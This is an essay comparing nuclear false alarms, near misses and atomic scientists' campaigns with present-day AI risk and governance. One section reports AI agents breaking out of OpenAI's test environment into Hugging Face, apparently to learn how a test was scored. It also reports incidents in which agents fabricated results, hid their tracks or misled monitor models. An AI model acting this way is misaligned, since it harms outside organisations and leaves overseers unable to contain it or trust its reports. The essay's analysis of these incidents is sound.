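The Soviet Union had false alarms too. On 26 September 1983 its satellite warning system reported one missile from the United States and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He had no launch button, although in many retellings he refuses to press one. His job was to assess the warning and pass it to his superiors,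 who could have waited for ground radars to confirm it. Still, another officer might have told them an attack was under way when tensions were high, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message hadn't reached the operators. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. There is little evidence beyond Yeltsin's remark for popular accounts that he was moments from retaliating, and relations with the United States were good enough to make a surprise attack seem absurd.

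### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for failures of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, so a small failure spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

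Other researchers, including Todd La Porte at Berkeley, were more optimistic. They had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that organisations can run dangerous technology very safely. To do so, leaders have to put safety first and pay for backups, and staff have to train constantly and learn from mistakes.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces. Both could explain why there had been no accidental nuclear war, though this seemed harder for Perrow's. Sagan therefore searched the archives for near misses and asked whether backups had helped and whether the organisations had learned.

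At Thule he found a disturbing example of a backup that was meant to prevent accidental war but created a new way for one to start. The B-52 circled above an early-warning radar so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could tell commanders whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the communications had merely failed. If the bomber had crashed into the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost both at the same moment and received a report of a nuclear explosion, which is what they expected to see at the start of a Soviet attack.

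Sagan also found little sign that officials learned from false alarms. On 28 October 1962, the day after the two incidents in the Cuban crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came into view, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later NORAD again mistook a test for an attack. Sagan noted that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than their own design of the warning system.

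*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, supports him on this. The new system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions. Despite NORAD's protests, the Air Force had made it use a standard type of computer that couldn't do the job. The Air Force had also divided responsibility for the contracts among four offices. NORAD was testing software on its live warning system because it had nowhere else to test it. After the November alarm, it built a separate test site for $16 million.

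According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also warned that a false alarm could have been worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test. This was plausible, since GAO's list of alarms includes a Soviet exercise on 15 March 1980, between the November and June failures, in which a submarine-launched missile seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

### Did the safeguards work?

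*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), from the London institute Chatham House, collects cases like these and argues that several came dangerously close to nuclear use. Bruno Tertrais disagrees in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017). He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful and that even the worst cases were not very close to disaster.

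Tertrais is most persuasive about the false alarms. In 1979 the warning display was wrong, but designers had given officers several independent sources of information, including satellites and radars, so that they could check one against another. The same was true in 1995, when radar operators had time to follow the rocket. The bombs at Thule also behaved as their designers intended. Even Petrov was part of a planned safeguard, since the Soviet Union had put an officer there to judge the computer's warnings.

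His argument is weaker for 1962. Nobody planned for the stairway on B-59 to be blocked, or for the northern lights to lead a pilot to Siberia while interceptors carried nuclear missiles. Goldsboro is hard to classify because the last switch was a planned safeguard and it worked, but Sandia's engineers knew it was unreliable. GAO was also less reassured than Brown about the warning system, and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

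Both readings can explain why there was no nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a workman in Arkansas dropped a heavy socket down a missile silo, and it punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead didn't go off. Arms Control Wonk (2019) asks how so many serious accidents could have happened without a nuclear explosion, and whether people were simply lucky.

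### What 81 years can tell us

In the mid-1970s American experts reviewed the safety of the whole nuclear stockpile and found that they couldn't say how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident. Senior officials decided that, since no weapon had exploded by accident, it was acceptable to "do more studies". They were treating the absence of accidental explosions as evidence of safety, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

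No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of having none would have been 0.99^81, or about 44%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, it would have been about 92%. An 81-year run without nuclear war is therefore about twice as likely if the lower figure is right. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of about 68% and the higher one 32%. It would take about 254 years without a nuclear war, until roughly 2199, for this evidence alone to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

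The real risk has varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other years. Survival may also be weaker evidence than this suggests, since nobody would be left to study the record after a war that killed everyone. But the record rules out very high risks. With a yearly risk of 10%, the chance of getting through 81 years would have been about one in 5,000.

The same calculation helps with the near misses. Tertrais examined 49 cases in all. This is what would have followed if each had carried the same chance of disaster:

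| Chance of disaster in each case | Chance of no disaster in 49 cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

The top row is hard to believe, so Tertrais is right that most of these cases can't have been as close as popular accounts suggest. But even a 1% chance of disaster would feel distant to the people involved, and 49 such cases would together carry a 39% chance of at least one disaster. Someone can therefore accept that almost every incident was distant and still believe that the world has been lucky. The absence of a disaster in all 49 cases favours a 0.1% chance per case over a 1% chance by only about three to two.

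The real number of close calls is presumably higher than 49. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that the list of known cases is biased and incomplete because governments keep so much secret. More cases would mean more chances for disaster, but also more occasions when something prevented it.

### AI systems that got out of their tests

AI now has a record of accidents too. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised four days later that its own AI agents, which were supposed to be confined to a test, were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, followed in August with its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another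 non-profit. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents used one internal service so heavily that it failed. Security staff investigated and locked it down, but didn't realise how serious the problem was. By then the agents had been breaking into other systems for some time. According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, two months passed before anyone understood what the agents were doing, and the agents also exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet.

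In the popular version of the incident, the agents broke in to steal the answers to a security test. OpenAI first described it that way, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Other companies reported smaller cases. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July. Google and Meta have made similar disclosures, according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, METR published a wider review, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents left their test environments,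 and others invented results or tried to cover their tracks.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot for us and the world". It promised to isolate its test environments better, restrict their internet access and spend more on monitoring its models' reasoning. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Companies still choose whether to report an incident.

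### Tests that reached the real world

The closest parallel is with NORAD in 1979, when a simulated attack reached the real warning system because NORAD was testing on live computers. In 2026, AI systems in simulated attacks reached real companies through gaps in the barriers around the tests. NORAD and the organisation running the AI tests had both believed that their tests were separate from the real world, and they responded by strengthening the separation.

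Perrow's theory also fits the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI had many agents and a lot of shared infrastructure, in which the agents found unintended connections. Events then moved faster than the staff could follow. Even the missed warning has a nuclear counterpart. On 28 May 1980, screens at two American command centres showed thousands of incoming missiles for a few seconds. Officers treated it as a random failure, and six days later the same fault led bomber crews to start their engines. A Senate inquiry learned that NORAD's equipment sent out false data two or three times a year and that nobody had kept a record of it.

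It is harder to show that pressure to get results causes both kinds of accident. The evidence is plain for nuclear weapons. A 1959 Sandia study concluded that absolute safety was impossible as long as the military wanted weapons ready for use, so safety was "a matter of playing percentages". AI companies are in a hurry too, but no one has shown that haste caused the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI let the outside investigators study only the week of the attack and gave them a few days in its offices, which was hardly enough to examine how the company makes decisions.

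AI developers compare well with nuclear governments on disclosure. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack within days and could read three reports on it within seven weeks. Soviet officers kept the B-59 incident quiet for decades, and Parker Jones's memo on the Goldsboro bomb, written at Sandia in 1969, stayed secret until 2013. But Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own reasons to disclose the attack, and when an agent misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, nobody else may ever find out.

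### Who made the last decision

In every false alarm a machine reported an attack and people decided what to do, so someone like Petrov had the chance to doubt the machine. At Hugging Face the machines acted and people found out afterwards. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could launch missiles semi-automatically if the country's leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons were going off, but even there a few officers in a bunker had a part in the decision. The accidents at Goldsboro and Thule involved no such decision, but those bombs weren't pursuing a goal and so wouldn't look for a way around their remaining safeguards.

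This makes the nuclear safeguards harder to copy than they seem. Officers could dismiss the 1979 alarm because the satellites and radars didn't share the fault in the display. AI companies use so many agents that they need other AI systems to help watch them, and those systems may share the agents' faults, which would make their checks much less useful. METR had this problem in its own investigation, where it used models similar to the ones involved to analyse what the agents had done. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning and called it "very credulous".

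The other large difference is that the AI incidents have done little harm so far, whereas the bomb at Goldsboro could have killed many people and spread dangerous fallout over thousands of square miles. But the lack of harm so far is the same kind of evidence as the clean record of the 1970s. If each of METR's 44 incidents had carried a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all of them would still have been 64%. The true chance was probably far lower for most of them, since many took place entirely inside a company, but nobody can learn it by counting incidents that ended well.

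After a near miss, a developer that has kept the AI model can run it again many times in a closed simulation, change the circumstances and see how often it goes further. Nuclear historians have never been able to do this. Nobody can rerun the events on B-59 without Arkhipov to see what Savitsky would have done, and NORAD couldn't reproduce its own 1979 failure even with the same equipment. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run such tests after serious incidents, and to ask whether an agent would have done something worse given the chance. The results would be imperfect, because the model might detect the test, but they would still tell us more about how close a near miss came to disaster than anyone is likely to learn about B-59.

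## Scientists who warned and campaigned

Many of the people who warn about AI systems escaping control build those systems for a living. Critics find this suspicious, since someone who truly feared a technology would presumably stop making it. Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that the physicists who built the atomic bomb also campaigned to control it. This answers the charge of insincerity well, but it doesn't show that such campaigns work, and the physicists mostly didn't get what they asked for.

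### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, some British physicists suspected he was after money.

Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939, and he began asking physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. The danger depended on how many neutrons each splitting nucleus released, which nobody had yet measured. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy and doubted that there would be enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

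By mid-March, Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had measured about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look just possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the group's papers. Szilard's friends also won over a rival laboratory in Washington, two prominent British physicists and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr. Under the scheme, physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that they got credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them and cooperating laboratories would share results privately.

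The scheme needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments, and in early April he refused. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away, and he believed in open science. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. On 22 April the group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

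Hatz reports that Katja Grace, in her 2015 study of Szilard, credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises the study, Joliot-Curie's refusal largely ended the effort at secrecy. But Weart describes a second attempt, in 1940, that worked.

A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a student measured carbon's absorption and found it low enough. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon too, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner had not realised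 this. That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of physicists check papers on fission before publication. Within a few weeks the committee was withholding everything sensitive.

The scientists clearly caused this result, because the government had left the matter to them, but its effect on the war is less certain. According to MIRI's summary, Szilard probably slowed the German programme, but this may have made little difference because the programme fell far behind for other reasons. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

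### Appeals before Hiroshima

Szilard's most famous act was to persuade Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939 about the possibility of a German bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Grace found that the letter led Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. In any case, Szilard and Einstein were asking the government to develop a weapon, which is easier than asking it to hold one back.

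Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to start negotiating international control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt he predicted an arms race and called for a full exchange of information, but gave no details of how control would work. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Churchill's view that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". That September the two leaders agreed in writing to reject his proposal and have him watched.

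Bohr's idea also had support inside the government. In the same month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. Still, it is hard to find any decision that Bohr changed.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. Their report recommended first demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. Within days the government's four scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

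Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, and 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. It asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. The petition travelled through military channels and reached the secretary of war's office on 1 August, while Truman was abroad. There is no sign that he saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

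Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that Szilard and his colleagues failed because they didn't make the decisions. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews their report and accepts a weaker conclusion, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. The weaker conclusion fits 1945 better, because Oppenheimer and the other three advisers had great influence without making the final decision, and they used it to recommend dropping the bomb.

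The Chicago scientists also disagreed with each other. In a July poll of 150 of them, 15% wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Another 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan, followed by a chance to surrender before full use. The remaining 39% preferred a demonstration elsewhere or keeping the weapon out of the war. Nobody explained what a military demonstration would involve, so either side could claim the support of the largest group.

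### The campaign for civilian control

Scientists could speak publicly only after Hiroshima, and they did so at once. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the Manhattan Project's laboratories formed associations to oppose it, and in November these united as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, now the Federation of American Scientists. About thirty scientists went to Washington to give interviews and speeches and explain the physics to politicians. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judges that they gained influence "in excess of their numbers".

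In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. The scientists were ahead until February 1946, when news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada revived support for military control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and favoured the May-Johnson bill, may have leaked the news, though some historians suspect the FBI. Congress kept civilian control but added a committee to represent the armed forces. Truman signed the law on 1 August.

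This was the scientists' best result in Washington. The government had backed the May-Johnson bill until they objected, which is good evidence that they made a difference, although McMahon and Truman had their own reasons to prefer civilian control. The scientists had also wanted more openness, but the new law made most information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it.

### The plan that Baruch changed

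The scientists' larger aim was international control. In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to propose a system, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal drafted one. Oppenheimer, the consultant who understood the physics, taught the others how a bomb worked and then wrote most of the plan.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report assumed that inspectors could not reliably catch a country diverting material from its own plants, so it proposed that no country should have such plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous facility, while countries ran power stations and did harmless research. An inspector wouldn't have to judge what a national enrichment plant was for, because its existence would be a violation. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if the system collapsed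 and governments seized what was on their soil, no one country would get them all.

The plan assumed that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that made it useless for bombs, so the authority could safely hand it out. Oppenheimer thought this was possible, but it didn't work as he hoped. The committee had relied on his expertise to make the plan, so nobody else on it was in a position to catch the mistake.

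Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. He left much of the mining to private companies, demanded "swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The process would also begin with a survey of Soviet uranium resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets at the start. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could abandon the process along the way. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post on lessons for AI, calls the American side of this bargain a "pinky promise".

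The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and it kept the veto. Each plan required the other side to make the dangerous move first. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then neither superpower expected an agreement, and both were negotiating for propaganda. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

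Zaidi and Dafoe give the scientists much of the credit for getting international control onto the agenda. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to the principle before his secretary of state could ask Moscow for anything in return. But the public was inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. The scientists also couldn't respond effectively when Truman chose Baruch. By then politicians and diplomats had stopped listening to many of them. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist", and the diplomat George Kennan thought members of the movement were as politically innocent as small children.

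The plan failed for several other reasons too, so better lobbying might not have saved it. But Baruch's changes to it are a warning for AI researchers. They too could write most of a proposal and then lose control of it when a government decides who presents it and in what order each side makes concessions.

### Fallout and the test ban

The next large campaign followed the fallout from Castle Bravo in 1954. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that asked governments to renounce war because of the hydrogen bomb. Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. The eleven signatories also included Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, and Joliot-Curie, who had turned down Szilard sixteen years earlier. The manifesto didn't persuade any government to give up war, but it led to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists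 from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957.

Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had also signed, chose a narrower aim. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an end to nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963 all three signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground.

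There is some evidence that the scientists helped bring about the treaty. Researchers in St Louis had collected children's milk teeth and shown that they contained rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. When President Kennedy presented the treaty to the public, he spoke of children with bone cancer and leukaemia. People knew about that danger because scientists had measured it. But a petition from 1958 can't explain why the treaty came in 1963. Kennedy and Khrushchev also had strong reasons of their own to negotiate after the Cuban missile crisis, and a partial ban needed no inspectors.

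In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground tests, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The stations would have helped to verify a complete test ban, but the two governments failed to agree on one. The partial test ban treaty of 1963 reduced fallout, which was what most of the public had worried about. It did little to slow the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

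Experts were divided here too. Teller argued publicly against a test ban and debated Pauling on television in 1958. He thought that the danger from fallout was tiny and that the Soviet Union would cheat.

### What Hiroshima changed

Critics say that AI researchers can't expect the hearing the atomic scientists got, because AI has had no Hiroshima. A defender can point out that Szilard, Bohr and Franck all gave their warnings before August 1945, when an atomic bomb was first used on a city. They relied on theory, much as AI researchers do. On the most important point, how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, the scientists who predicted a few years were closer than Groves, who suggested it could take twenty.

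A warning can be correct and worth acting on before a disaster. But the critics' claim is about whether such warnings succeed politically, and the early record supports them. None of the scientists' appeals to political leaders for restraint succeeded before Hiroshima. Physicists did succeed in censoring their own work in 1940, but that didn't require political leaders to act. After Hiroshima, scientists gained a public audience and won most of the fight over civilian control of atomic energy. The test ban also came after people had seen harm from fallout, first to the crew of the Lucky Dragon and then in children's teeth.

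The comparison is less damaging to AI researchers than it looks, because it was a crime for the atomic scientists to tell the public what they were working on until August 1945, the month Hiroshima was bombed. Groves kept people who worked on the bomb in separate groups, and his secrecy rules prevented even Bush and Conant from challenging his estimates effectively. Nobody was free to run a public campaign before Hiroshima, so we can't tell how far one would have got without the bombing. AI researchers can give interviews, publish evidence and sign open letters.

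A disaster isn't enough to produce an international agreement. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed within 18 months of Hiroshima, even though the public was frightened and the scientists were famous. Anyone who expects a serious AI accident to lead to an agreement has to explain why the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki didn't.

### What AI researchers have asked for

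In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. The one-sentence statement published in May said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November Britain held the first AI safety summit, where 28 countries acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. The letter and the statement may have helped bring this about, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the effects are hard to separate.

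Unlike Rotblat's colleagues, some AI researchers have resigned to speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work made modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about its dangers. In 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that the company could take back their shares if they criticised it, and OpenAI dropped the rule within days. The change was small, but it is unusually clear that the disclosure caused it. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had left before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

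The largest campaign by people still in the industry is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that about 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed by the end of July. It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to control the results. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such work.

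The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down later and didn't call for any change of pace now, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This is largely why so many people could sign. Gold (2026) overstated their request in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reporting that they had urged the government to slow AI down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to panic. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

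The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter the same day. Several of the people who signed in 2026 could slow down part of the industry themselves, whereas Szilard's 70 signatories in 1945 had to send their petition up through a military chain of command.

### What had followed by December 2026

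On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises its three proposals. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reported that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

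The proposal on China has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan, because it asks a rival to cooperate while the United States keeps its lead. The two governments did agree in September to hold talks, however. Later that month the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to his evaluators.

Progress in AI didn't slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that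 smaller research projects would continue. Even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, at double the previous year's speed it would still do about 77% more than it did that year.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait longer, as part of a law that would also cover risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators. Hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. Earlier in the month, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, had made a similar appeal to the Congress that takes office in January.

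Four months after the employees' letter, the campaign had produced voluntary commitments, diplomatic talks and proposals for laws. It isn't clear how much of this the letter caused. OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and that incident would have put pressure on the companies anyway. Historians have the same trouble separating the effects of Pauling's petition from those of the Cuban missile crisis.

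### One government or several companies

The atomic scientists had one government to persuade. It silenced them during the war and could go on harassing them afterwards (the FBI collected more than 1,500 pages on Einstein). But if they had convinced Truman, the American programme would have changed course. An AI researcher who convinces one company changes only that company, and its competitors may move ahead.

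Szilard's 1939 pact is a better precedent for an agreement between AI companies than anything that happened after the Manhattan Project began. Joliot-Curie's reasons for refusing would be familiar to an AI executive: he might lose credit and funding, others might not comply, and the results would probably leak. A voluntary pact also becomes less reliable with each added member. If six companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping their promise, the chance that all six would keep it would be about 53%.

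The pact that worked in 1940 had advantages the earlier one lacked. Germany was overrunning France, so American physicists took the danger more seriously, and they no longer needed agreement from Paris. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, and Breit's committee arranged for authors to get credit later. AI companies have nothing like that editor, though outside evaluators could do part of his job if every leading company gave them access. A company that slows down also loses customers, and getting credit later for being first would not bring them back.

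The builders of AI also have far more money at stake. Manhattan Project scientists drew salaries, whereas many AI researchers own shares in their employers. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew when the training was due to start. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The newsletter's author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

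Amodei's financial interest is a reason to check what he says, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, just as Szilard's patent didn't show that he was wrong about chain reactions. A company that is ahead may profit from rules that hold back its competitors, so its support for those rules is weak evidence of danger. Giving up shares in order to speak is better evidence that someone is sincere, though not that they are right.

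The most important difference is that AI researchers still disagree about whether the danger is real. By the summer of 1945 the physicists were arguing about what to do with the bomb, and after the first test nobody could doubt that it worked. In this respect AI researchers are closer to the physicists of early 1939, when Fermi, Bohr and Joliot-Curie all thought Szilard was worrying too soon. Those physicists could settle much of their argument by counting neutrons, but nobody has found a measurement that would do the same for the danger of losing control of an AI system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if people do their jobs, without really arguing for it.

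Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest a different role for researchers, which is to develop the technical means of checking agreements on military AI. Their example comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so scientists built a detector that could tell them apart by the pattern of neutrons they gave off, without anyone opening the missile. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI, because researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings and reach a conclusion about its dangers that other experts would accept.

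Scientists could rarely make governments want an agreement, but they could help verify one when governments did want it. That help is probably the most useful part of the precedent. AI researchers can start on verification work without waiting for a disaster or for their competitors to agree.

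## Whether stressing the differences excuses inaction

Governments can fund work on verification and still put off any restriction on AI. Some people who want restrictions suspect that stressing how AI differs from nuclear weapons makes this delay easier. In August 2026, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, complained in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* of a "regulatory double standard". He points out that private companies may not build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and that the United States was fighting a war to keep Iran from building one. Yet he says the United States asks nothing of a company whose own chief executive calls its technology comparably dangerous.

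This argument requires AI to be about as dangerous as a bomb, but not to work like one. The word "nothing" is too strong, since the European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most powerful models, including American developers. Daalder also chooses the wrong part of the nuclear industry for comparison. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI company with a useful and dangerous product is in a similar position, so treating it consistently would mean requiring a licence, not necessarily banning private ownership.

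People who stress the differences between AI and nuclear weapons could be at fault for demanding a perfect precedent, using AI's novelty to justify forecasts that no one can check against a record, or overlooking that many of the differences make AI harder to control.

### Demanding a perfect precedent

Every historical case differs from AI somehow, so anyone who insists on an exact match will learn from none of them. Kluth grants that much about the present alarm over AI is new, but says people have about eight decades of experience in thinking about man-made extinction. Hatz similarly says that nuclear history can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons.

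Few critics, if any, seem to demand an exact match. Horowitz and Kahn grant that no analogy is perfect, then object to one proposal because of three specific differences, as the relevance rule requires. Klyman and Piliero write that "no one analogy is complete" and take this as a reason to use several.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy, by Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche of the Carnegie Endowment, is more open to this criticism. In the Russian version on Minval Politika, they conclude that AI is unlike any past technology and that its system of regulation must therefore be unique too. Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, uses "different" instead of "unique", which is easier to defend.

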